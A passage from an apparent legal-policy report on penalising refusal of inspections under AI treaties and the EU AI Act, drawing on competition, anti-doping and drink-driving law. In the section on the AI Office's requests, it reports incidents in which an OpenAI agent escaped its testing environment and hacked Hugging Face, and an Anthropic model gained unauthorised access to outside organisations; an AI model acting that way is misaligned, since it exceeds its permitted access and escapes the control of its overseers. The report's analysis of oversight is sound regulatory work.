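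An AI inspectorate with a reliable register of chips could set an upper limit on the possible breach in the same way. A site with only 100 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 operations. If such a site opened two months ago and turns inspectors away, its operator has broken the access duty, but the site cannot have completed a banned training run by itself.

### When silence calls for an explanation

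Criminal courts have had to decide how far they may hold a person's silence against him. *John Murray v. the United Kingdom* (1996), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a man whom police found coming down the stairs of a house in Northern Ireland where the IRA was holding a captive. The captive testified that the IRA had forced him to record a confession, and that he had seen Murray pulling the tape out of a cassette. Police found the tangled tape. Murray never explained his presence, either to the police or at his trial, and the judge drew strong inferences from his silence and convicted him.

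In Murray v United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights held that a conviction may not rest "solely or mainly" on silence. But if the other evidence clearly calls for an explanation that the accused should be able to give, a court may take his silence into account. The prosecution must first produce a case that could, if believed, prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused must have been warned of the possible consequences of silence. In Northern Ireland, the judge also had to give reasons for any inference, which an appeal court could review. The European Court rejected Murray's complaint about the inferences drawn from his silence.

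Amnesty International had argued that such inferences compel people to speak and shift the burden of proof to the accused. The court accepted that there was some indirect compulsion, but did not think the burden had shifted, given how much other evidence there was. It was more willing to shift the burden in the Litvinenko case, where the accused was a state.

In the data centre case, the *Murray* test would also require more than a locked gate and a jump in power use. Chip records and a credible whistleblower who described the training run might be enough to call for an answer. The worked example roughly illustrates what "mainly" could mean. Evidence that raises the probability of guilt from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by 9. A refusal that then raises it to 89 percent multiplies them by 8, so the refusal supplies almost half the evidential weight, which is uncomfortably close to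 being the main evidence.

*Murray* protects people facing criminal charges, so it does not bind a tribunal hearing a case between states, but it could matter for national AI laws that make company executives criminally liable. The court stressed that Murray's silence was not itself an offence and contrasted his case with *Funke v. France*, in which customs authorities had prosecuted a man to make him provide evidence of his own suspected offences. A law that punished an executive for refusing to answer questions and then used the refusal to convict her of illegal training would therefore be harder to defend than a treaty that did the same to a state.

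Murray won on another point, because the police had denied him a lawyer for 48 hours, when his silence could already damage his defence. An AI law could avoid this problem by giving an operator a clear warning and a few hours to get legal advice, while ordering it to preserve all logs.

### Making innocent refusals rarer

Treaty drafters can reduce the share of innocent operators who refuse. At Kumchang-ri, the Americans entered "on an exceptional basis" at North Korea's invitation, so North Korea could refuse or demand payment without obviously breaking a rule. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a much clearer rule. The host state must give access within 24 hours once the treaty's executive council calls for a challenge inspection. Both the host state and the state that requested the inspection approve the inspectors, so a government that fears a particular inspector can object to that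 person and still admit the others. The treaty would need to limit such objections, or a guilty state could use them to delay the inspection.

Inspection methods that reveal less would leave fewer excuses for refusal. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes analysing sensitive records on small computing clusters that both sides have secured, so that inspectors never see the model weights. As of 2025, according to the paper, many of these technologies still had to be built or properly tested. A simpler measure, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to build AI data centres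 away from sensitive military installations, so that a government could admit inspectors to a data centre without giving them access to a military base.

If such measures cut innocent refusals to 2 percent, and 80 percent of the guilty still refused, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 10 percent to about 82 percent, or from 50 percent to about 98 percent. Some guilty operators would probably start letting inspectors in and hope they missed something. If only 40 percent of the guilty refused, the probabilities after a refusal would be about 69 and 95 percent. A refusal would still be strong evidence, and the guilty operators who let inspectors in would risk discovery.

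A clear duty to accept inspections does not make a refusal much stronger evidence of a hidden breach when the motive for refusing lies outside the treaty. New START had detailed inspection rules, and the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under it by February 2023. Russia still stopped them, during a wider conflict with the United States over Ukraine. A state that bars inspectors from its data centres in a similar dispute will have broken a clear rule, but its refusal may provide very little evidence about what it has trained.

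## How heavy must the penalty for refusal be?

If refusing inspection is a breach in itself, it can carry a penalty even when it proves little. The main weakness of this approach is that if the penalty for refusal is lighter than the one for the underlying breach, a guilty operator will refuse, accept the lighter penalty and keep the banned model.

### When refusing pays

European competition law sets a lower maximum fine for refusing an inspection than for the breach the inspection might uncover. The European Commission investigates cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or divide up markets, and it can order an inspection of a company's offices. Under Regulation 1/2003, in the consolidated text published by the European Union (2009), the Commission may fine a company up to 1 percent of its previous year's turnover for refusing an inspection and up to 10 percent for taking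 part in a cartel.

Suppose a company belongs to a cartel, and the records in its offices would certainly prove it. Suppose also that the Commission always imposes the maximum and adds the two fines together. If the company lets the inspectors in, it pays 10 percent. If it keeps them out, it pays 1 percent, plus another 10 percent if the Commission proves the cartel some other way, such as through another member's confession. If the chance of that is 50 percent, refusing costs 6 percent on average. Refusing is cheaper whenever the chance of proof without access is below 90 percent.

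More generally, refusing lowers the expected penalty if the penalty for refusal is smaller than (*q* − *p*) × *B*. *B* is the penalty for the underlying breach, *q* is the chance of proving that breach if the inspectors get in, and *p* is the chance of proving it if they do not. In the cartel example, *q* is 100 percent and *B* is 10 percent of turnover.

| Penalty for refusing, as a share of annual turnover | Refusing pays if the chance of proof without access is below |
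|---|---|
| 1 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 percent, plus the maximum daily penalty for a year | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | Never |

If the maximum fines are equal, a guilty company gains nothing by refusing, because refusal costs as much as a proven cartel. A smaller penalty is enough if inspections are less reliable. If inspectors would find proof only 70 percent of the time, letting them in costs a guilty company 7 percent on average, so a 7 percent fine for refusal would deter every guilty company in the example.

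The daily penalties in the table come from Article 24 of the regulation. The Commission can charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to submit to an inspection. At the maximum rate, that adds up to 5 percent of annual turnover over a year. The daily penalties and the 1 percent fine would together take 657 days to reach 10 percent of annual turnover.

Daily penalties work reasonably well against a company whose incriminating records will still exist when it gives in, but badly against one that can use the delay to destroy them. Thirty days of delay would cost at most about 0.4 percent of annual turnover in daily penalties, or 1.4 percent with the fine. If the company used those days to shred enough paper to halve the chance of proof, it would save 5 percent. The Commission can also reduce the final daily penalty once the company complies. An AI operator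 could delete its training logs in much less than 30 days, so daily penalties would need to start very high.

The example exaggerates the problem in one respect. If a company resists an inspection, the EU member state must help the inspectors, with the police if appropriate, so refusal probably delays the inspection only briefly. An international AI inspectorate would have no police to call, so it would have to rely much more on the penalty to deter refusal.

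In another respect, the example is too optimistic, because a guilty AI company can lose more than the fine. If the inspectorate proves a banned training run, the company may also have to delete the model. Suppose the model is worth 20 percent of a year's turnover, and the fines for refusal and for the banned run are 10 percent each. Letting inspectors in then costs the company 30 percent. Refusing costs 10 percent, plus another 30 percent if the inspectorate proves the run anyway, so refusing is still cheaper when the chance of proof is below about 67 percent. Equal fines are therefore not enough to deter refusal if the banned activity is valuable. An order to shut down the site until inspectors have seen it would help, but the company could still use a copy of the model elsewhere.

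Heavier penalties also affect innocent companies, which weigh the fine against the harm they would suffer if their secrets leaked. A fine of 10 percent of turnover would persuade many of them to admit inspectors, which would make the remaining refusals stronger evidence of a hidden breach. But a company that expects a leak of its model weights to cost it 15 percent of turnover would still refuse, and would pay the same fine as a guilty one. A high penalty is much easier to justify if inspectors can keep what they see from leaking.

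### A broken seal in Munich

Fines for obstruction can be far below the ceiling. In May 2006, Commission officials inspected the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company that they suspected of anti-competitive agreements. They did not finish that day, so they locked the selected documents in a room and put a plastic seal on the door. The next morning they found the word "VOID" on the seal, which appears permanently when a seal of this kind is removed. The German broadcaster DW reported pieces of glue around one seal, as if someone had tried to stick it back on. The officials had not yet listed the documents, so they could not tell whether any were missing.

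In January 2008 the Commission fined E.ON €38 million for the broken seal. *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach* (2010), an alert from the law firm Crowell, describes this as the first case of its kind. E.ON appealed twice and lost both times. *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on the second appeal, explains that a company claiming the seal might have been defective must produce evidence, because otherwise the Commission could never rely on seals. AI inspectors who seal a server room would need the same rule.

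The judges held that breaking a seal is particularly serious in itself. They also held that the fine was not excessive, since it came to 0.14 percent of E.ON's annual turnover and the company could have faced 10 percent if the Commission had proved anti-competitive practices. This is a good answer to E.ON's complaint that the fine was too high, but the fine may have been too low to deter a guilty company. A company expecting the maximum cartel fine would gain by removing documents and paying the 0.14 percent, as long as this cut the chance of the larger fine by more than 1.4 percentage points.

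The Commission could have fined E.ON up to 1 percent, or roughly €270 million. However, it did not show that E.ON had taken anything, and it had to prove only negligence. A fine of that size would have been very harsh if the cause was carelessness.

The officials could have avoided part of this difficulty by listing the documents before they left. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly record a cryptographic hash of each log file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone broke the seal overnight, the inspectors could at least tell which files had changed or disappeared.

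### Athletes who refuse a sample

Anti-doping law comes much closer to equal penalties for refusal and doping. Article 2.3 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) makes it a violation in itself to evade, refuse or fail to give a sample without a compelling justification.

A new Code replaces that one on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia, the country's anti-doping body. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps the four-year ban for refusal but adds some intermediate bans for positive tests. Both versions distinguish "specified" substances, which athletes are more likely to have taken for reasons other than improving performance, from others such as anabolic steroids.

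| Violation | Usual ban under the 2021 Code | Usual ban under the 2027 Code |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a sample | 4 years, or 2 to 4 in exceptional circumstances | The same |
| Positive test, non-specified substance | 4 years, or 2 if the athlete proves it was unintentional | 4 years, or 3 or 2 depending on what the athlete proves |
| Positive test, specified substance | 2 years, or 4 if the authorities prove intent | 2 years, or 4 if the authorities prove intent, reduced to 3 if the use was unrelated to performance |
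| Three missed tests or filing failures in 12 months | 2 years, or as little as 1 | The same |

An athlete who knows that her sample contains steroids gains little by refusing to give it. She would get about the same ban as for a positive test, and if she gives the sample, the laboratory might miss the drug.

For less serious violations, refusing a test brings a much longer ban than failing one. The 2021 Code sets a three-month ban for some recreational drugs if the athlete took them out of competition and for reasons unrelated to sport, and the 2027 Code cuts this to two months. An athlete who panics after a party and refuses the test could get four years instead. The penalty is this severe because the authorities don't know which drug they would have found, and a lower penalty for refusal would mostly help athletes with something worse to hide.

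The rule is also tolerable because a clean athlete has little reason to refuse. Giving a urine sample may be embarrassing, but it does not reveal her training methods. An AI company that admits inspectors to its server halls may risk exposing its most valuable secret, so the same rule would penalize innocent companies more often.

Under the anti-doping Code, elite athletes have to say where testers can find them. An athlete who is repeatedly somewhere else usually gets a ban of at most two years, half the ban for an open refusal, and two missed tests in a year bring no ban. However, a panel cannot reduce the two years if there is serious suspicion that the athlete was avoiding tests, and authorities who can prove deliberate evasion can charge it under Article 2.3. An AI operator could exploit a similar gap between missed and refused inspections with a broken lift, an absent site manager or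 a visa that arrives too late. An AI treaty could treat repeated delays as a refusal after a set number of failed visits.

### Drivers who refuse a breath test

American drink-driving law treats the same refusal both as a breach in itself and as evidence of another breach. In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a driver who ran a stop sign, staggered out of his car and failed simple sobriety tests. He refused a blood alcohol test three times, saying he was too drunk to pass it. South Dakota could revoke a driver's licence for a year for refusing, and prosecutors could also use the refusal as evidence of drunk driving at trial.

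The court held, by seven votes to two, that using Neville's refusal as evidence against him did not violate the constitutional right against self-incrimination. The state could lawfully have forced him to take the test but gave him a choice instead, and attaching consequences to one option did not compel him to testify against himself. The police had warned him about his licence but not that prosecutors could use the refusal against him. The court thought the warning was still fair because it made clear that refusing had consequences.

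Neville's case illustrates why a legislature might want both to penalise refusal and to allow it as evidence. The state had already revoked his licence after an earlier drink-driving conviction, so the penalty for refusing, which was losing his licence, probably meant little to him. The prosecution could still tell the jury about the refusal. But the court said that a positive test supports a "far stronger" inference of drunkenness than a refusal does, so a very drunk driver could still be better off refusing.

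Some states go further than South Dakota did and make refusal a crime. The *2019 Campaign Report* (2019), which rates states on drink-driving policy, describes a limit that the Supreme Court set in 2016. States may prosecute a driver for refusing a warrantless breath test, but not for refusing a warrantless blood test, which is more intrusive. An AI law could similarly set heavy penalties for withholding a power reading but require a judge's approval before any penalty for withholding model weights.

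Breath test refusal rates vary widely by state. *Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014) reports 2011 rates for 34 jurisdictions, ranging from 1 percent in Puerto Rico to 82 percent in Florida, with a median of 18 percent. An earlier study, *Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement* (Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup, 2005), reviews each state's laws as well as its refusal rates. The table combines figures from the two studies for seven states.

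| State | 2001 | 2005 | 2011 | Was refusal a crime in the 2005 study's review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5% | 6% | 4% | Yes, if a court then convicted the driver of drink-driving |
| Nebraska | 6% | 6% | 6% | Yes |
| Minnesota | 15% | 13% | 13% | Yes |
| Ohio | 40% | 39% | No figure | Yes |
| Louisiana | 46% | 39% | 23% | No |
| Florida | 37% | 40% | 82% | Only a second refusal, under a new law |
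| New Hampshire | 82% | 81% | 72% | No |

Zwicker and colleagues found that in 2001 drivers refused 18 percent of tests on average in states that made refusal a crime, and 26 percent in other states. The difference was not statistically significant. Only seven states in the first group had usable data, and Ohio's rate was about eight times California's. From 1996 to 2001, refusals fell significantly in eight states, two of which made refusal a crime, and rose significantly in seven states, none of which did. This is consistent with penalties deterring refusals, but the states differed in many other ways, and the numbers are small.

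Reported refusals in Florida doubled after the state made a second refusal a crime, but the increase is not good evidence that the law failed. Namuswe and colleagues warned that many states did not record tests that drivers passed, which makes refusal rates look too high, and that states may have changed how they collected data between 2005 and 2011. They did not investigate why Florida's rate had risen.

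Zwicker and colleagues also interviewed police, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers in five states with above-average refusal rates. In all five, repeat offenders faced lighter consequences for refusing the test than for failing it. In Oklahoma, repeat offenders usually refused, while most first-time offenders reportedly took the test. This is roughly what we would expect from the cartel example.

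In Connecticut, by contrast, three-quarters of the drivers who refused were first-time offenders, who would have done better to take the test and fail. Many reportedly did not understand the consequences. A penalty deters only people who know about it, and a drunk driver at the roadside is badly placed to compare penalties. An AI company with a legal department would compare them more carefully, so the size of the penalty should matter more to it.

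State officials told Namuswe and colleagues that refusals would stay high as long as failing a test carried a heavier penalty than refusing one. They recommended licence suspensions for refusal at least as long as those for failing. Some states avoid the problem by obtaining the evidence anyway. In at least one part of Louisiana, a judge issued warrants for blood tests after drivers refused the breath test, which reportedly eliminated the problem when police obtained a warrant, since drivers no longer gained anything by refusing. Power meters and chip records held outside an AI company's control could have a similar effect, by making it more likely that a breach could be proved without an inspection.

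### Convicting Al Capone of tax evasion

If refusal carries the same penalty as the underlying breach, an inspectorate can punish a guilty company without proving what it did. In a 2005 essay named after Al Capone, the Chicago gangster convicted of tax evasion, the American law professors Daniel Richman and William Stuntz argued that convicting someone of a lesser offence in place of the real one hides the real wrong from the public. Voters cannot easily tell whether the authorities are dealing with organised crime, and other gangsters may learn only to be more careful with their taxes.

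The same could happen under an AI treaty. If the inspectorate fines a company for refusing inspection and closes the case, other countries do not learn whether a banned model exists. The company's competitors may conclude that they can train one too if they budget for the fine.

A good reply is that refusing inspection is much closer to the real wrong than Capone's tax evasion was. Capone's unpaid taxes were not why people feared him. But states that agree not to train certain models do so partly because they can check on each other, and a refusal damages that arrangement even if the data centre was only mining Bitcoin. The World Anti-Doping Agency makes a similar argument in a comment in the 2027 Code, which insists that missed tests are not just "paperwork violations" because they make doped athletes harder to catch and weaken public confidence in clean ones, as an outright refusal surely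 does too.

This reply justifies a serious penalty for refusal, but the public still does not have the missing information. The Anti-Doping Code arguably makes this problem worse, because Article 1 defines doping as any violation on the Code's list, including refusal. Someone who reads that an athlete received a four-year ban for doping cannot tell whether a laboratory found steroids or the athlete refused to be tested. An AI treaty could require the inspectorate to publish which breach it found and which questions remain open.

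A treaty could also ensure that a penalty for refusal doesn't settle the charge for the underlying breach. Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission normally has three years to fine a company for obstructing an inspection and five years to fine it for a cartel, so it can still pursue the cartel after the time limit for the obstruction has passed. A treaty could go further and suspend the time limit for the underlying breach for as long as a state or company keeps inspectors out.

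## What do AI laws in force do when a company refuses access?

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force, and like EU competition law it punishes refusing access as a separate breach. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as manipulating people or scoring them unfairly, and sets duties for companies that build AI models. It does not ban training runs, whatever their size, so the operator in the data centre example would not be breaking a European prohibition.

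Most of the Act's rules on refusal took effect in the summer of 2026. Amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, the power to inspect companies' premises. On 2 August the Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

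The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products built on models. GPT-6, for example, is a model, and a chatbot that runs on it is a system. The consequences of refusing access depend on which of the two the Commission is investigating.

### The same maximum fine for refusal and breach

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the company breaks the Act's main rules on models, fails to answer a request for information, gives a misleading answer, or does not let the Commission evaluate its model. In each case the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusal, but the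 official text of Article 101 contains no such limit.

A guilty company cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing access, because the maximum is the same for refusal as for the underlying breach. But refusing may still help it avoid having to withdraw its model from the European market.

Article 101 leaves it unclear whether a company that refuses access and also breaks the main rules faces a single 3 percent ceiling for both breaches or a separate ceiling for each. Under a single ceiling, a company that had already paid the maximum for refusing could not be fined again if the Commission later proved the other breach.

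For some duties, the Commission hardly needs to choose between punishing a refusal and proving the underlying breach. A company must keep technical documentation on its model to give to the AI Office on request. If it refuses to hand over the documentation, it defeats the purpose of that duty, whether or not the documents exist. This reasoning does not help the Commission determine, for example, whether the company assessed its model's risks honestly.

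### Prohibited uses of AI

Article 99 of the Act, which covers AI systems, sets a much higher maximum fine for prohibited uses, at 7 percent of turnover or €35 million. National authorities enforce most of these prohibitions. The AI Office enforces them where the same company provides both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The amendments added Articles 75a to 75d, which set out the AI Office's powers in these cases. ai-act-law.eu's online copy of the new text, *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*, places refusing a binding demand in Article 99's middle tier of fines and giving misleading answers in the lowest. The table compares these maximum fines with those for models. In every case, the higher of the two amounts normally applies.

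| What the company did | Model | System that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the main rules | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for a prohibited use |
| Refused a binding demand for information or access | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Gave misleading information | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

For AI systems, then, a company hiding a prohibited use faces the problem described in the last section. If an inspection were certain to prove that use, refusing it would lower the company's expected fine whenever the chance of proof without access was below 57 percent.

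A company that sends the AI Office edited logs faces a maximum fine a third as large as one that openly refuses to send them. This seems the wrong way round, because after an open refusal the Office at least knows what it has not seen. The Office might argue that handing over false records is also a failure to comply with a binding demand, which would raise the maximum fine to 3 percent. But the law has a specific rule for misleading information, and a court might well apply that instead.

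Access matters more for some questions than for others. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) applies the ban to systems intended for this purpose and to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Investigators can test a public image generator without the company's help, so a refusal would not hide much of what the generator does. But they would probably need internal records to learn what the company knew about misuse and how it responded.

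### Entering the building

The AI Office's inspection powers resemble those in competition law. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* lets officials enter business premises, examine and copy data, question staff, and seal rooms or records. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that any use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

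These powers reach only premises in the EU. If a company's servers and engineers are in California, European police cannot force entry, and the AI Office has to rely on fines and on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that the Office also has no exclusive competence over systems used for law enforcement or border management. The Act does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, so a government could lawfully turn the Office away from the military data centres where secrecy is most likely to cause a dispute.

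The Office can charge daily penalties until a company submits to an inspection, but the maximum is poorly drafted. Article 75c sets it at 5 percent of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. If this means average daily turnover, as in competition law, the penalties would take at least 292 days to make up the difference between the maximum fines for refusal and for a prohibited use. If it means annual turnover, they could do so in one day. A court would probably prefer the lower figure, since Article 75c also requires the penalties to be proportionate.

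The provision on inspectors' warnings has a smaller drafting problem. Article 75a requires the AI Office to inform the company of the fines in Article 99's lowest tier, but Article 75c puts refusal in the middle tier. A company fined 3 percent might complain that the Office had warned it of only 1 percent. The Office could avoid this complaint by mentioning both fine levels.

Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, much as the ICJ ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence. A company that deletes its logs despite such an order commits a separate breach.

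### Access to a model's weights

When the AI Office is investigating a system, the police can help it enter a company's offices. The rules on models contain no equivalent power, so the Commission has to ask the company for access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access it may ask for. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the company may have to provide access to its source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and let evaluators inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can demand all the access the company's own employees have.

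The regulation covers partial access as well as open refusal. A company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, so it could not comply by offering a very slow connection or a version of the model with half its functions switched off. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would show what the evaluators did. This keeps the company from learning which tests the Commission runs, but outsiders may then be working near the company's most valuable secret while some of its security logging is off.

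A company may comment on the independence of outside experts the Commission appoints, but it cannot veto them. The experts must commit to confidentiality and security protocols and declare their interests. The Commission considers any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission sets the deadline for access case by case. Before the deadline passes, a company can ask for more time, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. This is more flexible than a fixed limit, such as 24 hours, but it lets a reluctant company negotiate over the deadline.

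Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file. This gives a company accused of refusing access a fair chance to show that the request was invalid or that it complied.

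A company would struggle to escape a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. For the refusal itself, the five years do not begin until the refusal ends.

### What the Commission can conclude from a refusal

Nothing in Article 101, Articles 75a to 75c or the implementing regulation lets the Commission presume that a company broke the Act's main rules because it refused access. The only comparable rule in the implementing regulation lets the Commission treat information as not secret if a company does not identify or justify its business secrets when asked. The Commission may also ignore a company's late reply to its preliminary findings, which could leave the company without its best evidence.

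The EU's 2022 regulation on foreign subsidies has a stronger rule. If a company does not cooperate, the Commission can decide the case on the facts available, and the result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated. If the missing information concerns whether a payment from a foreign government benefited the company, the Commission may treat the company as having benefited. EU lawmakers could have put a similar rule in the AI Act but did not.

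The Commission could probably still cite a refusal alongside stronger evidence. In competition cases, EU courts generally let the Commission rely on any relevant evidence, but it has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. A refusal under the AI Act is therefore a breach that can be fined, and at most it can also be used as evidence of another breach.

A refusal can also lead to stronger measures even if the regulator does not infer guilt from it. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance. If a company gives an empty answer to a written question, the Commission may therefore demand access to the model itself, and it can fine the company for refusing that too.

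But refusal may also limit what the Commission can do. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about risks on a European scale. A company that prevents the evaluation prevents the Commission from meeting this condition. The same article also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, without requiring an evaluation first. It would be odd, though, if refusal blocked the milder order but not these harsher measures.

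The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage. After a prima facie finding that the company infringed the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. An open refusal might be enough for that finding, because the Act requires companies to supply the information requested, but it would not show a risk of serious damage. If the model had already broken into outside computers and its developer would not let anyone test it, the Commission would have a decent case for both the infringement and the risk.

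A company would probably challenge such an order in court. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under provisions that let it make detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings, but keeping a product off the market goes beyond procedure.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of their models. The Office also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not answered its informal questions.

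The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In investigations of AI systems, Article 75a distinguishes a simple request, which a company has no duty to answer, from a request made by binding decision. If a company chooses to answer a simple request, its answer must be correct and not misleading. EU competition law has a similar distinction.

The rules on models are less clear. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the company "shall supply the information requested" and does not mention simple requests. Together with Article 101, it seems to allow a fine for ignoring the first request. But Euractiv describes a two-stage process, in which the Commission can send a new request if the first goes unanswered, and the company risks a fine if it ignores the second. The two-stage process seems sensible, since a company should know when its silence becomes a breach. The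 Commission could remove the doubt by stating in each request whether the company can be fined for not answering.

In the autumn, the EU AI Office sent further requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but it considered them insufficient.

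Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a testing environment, and the Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore refuse by arguing that the Office had no right to ask. The Office could reasonably reply that it may need the answers to find out whether the model was already on the market or whether a released model shared the same fault. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected a similar excuse from Canada.

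The Commission later asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month. No refusal had become public, so the Act's fines for refusal remained untested.

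The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Dialogues probably produce more information from willing companies, and the companies in closest contact with the Office received fewer formal requests in August. But an evasive answer in a dialogue does not start a deadline or give a clear basis for a fine.

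A regulator that gets an answer may still be unable to check it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to move from requests to evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. Their concern is reasonable, especially for AI systems, where the maximum fine for misleading information is low and a false answer therefore costs relatively little.

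The Commission has pursued a company over unanswered requests for information in a case outside the AI Act. It reached the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had failed to comply with several such requests, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

### Withheld evidence in civil courts

EU law lets judges presume a fact from a refusal when an injured person sues over a defective product. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

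Suppose an AI system that controls an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. The patient sues, but only the manufacturer has the system's logs. Under Article 9 of the directive, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must also protect trade secrets where needed.

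If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective. The patient still has to prove the injury and that the defect caused it, although other presumptions may help prove causation. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption of a defect, most obviously by producing the logs and showing that the pump worked properly.

This is a rebuttable presumption with a fairly low threshold. It is much easier to justify here than in the data centre example, because a patient with an overdose already has some evidence that something went wrong. A mistaken presumption is also less serious here, because no court has found that the company broke a prohibition, although the company pays compensation it did not owe.

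The directive has two important gaps when used against prohibited AI. First, it covers harm such as death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own, which are the kinds of harm that many of the uses banned by the AI Act cause. Second, a company has to disclose only evidence that it has, so if it never kept logs, it may have nothing to withhold. The court can still apply another presumption if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and a defect is likely.

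The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, came closer to inferring a breach. If a company disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The company could have rebutted this presumption too. Because the proposal covered fault-based claims under national law, it could have helped some victims of discrimination whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

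In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European law therefore includes the presumption that a product is defective, but not the proposed presumption that a company broke a legal duty.

### Questions a company need not answer

A failure to answer is a breach only if the authorities were entitled to an answer. EU courts have limited what the Commission can make a company say about its own wrongdoing, beginning with *Orkem v Commission* in 1989. The Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemical company, of fixing prices. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents even if they helped to prove the infringement. But the Commission could not force Orkem to give answers that amounted to admitting the infringement, which the Commission had to prove.

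The court accepted factual questions about who had attended producers' meetings. It objected to a question about every step or concerted measure taken to support price increases, because answering it would have meant confessing to a price-fixing agreement.

Most of what AI inspectors want would pass this test, including chip logs, test results and the names of staff who approved a release. Inspectors should not ask a company to explain how it designed a chatbot to manipulate users unlawfully, because asking that assumes the company broke the law. A company that declines to answer that question but hands over the design documents has not meaningfully refused access.

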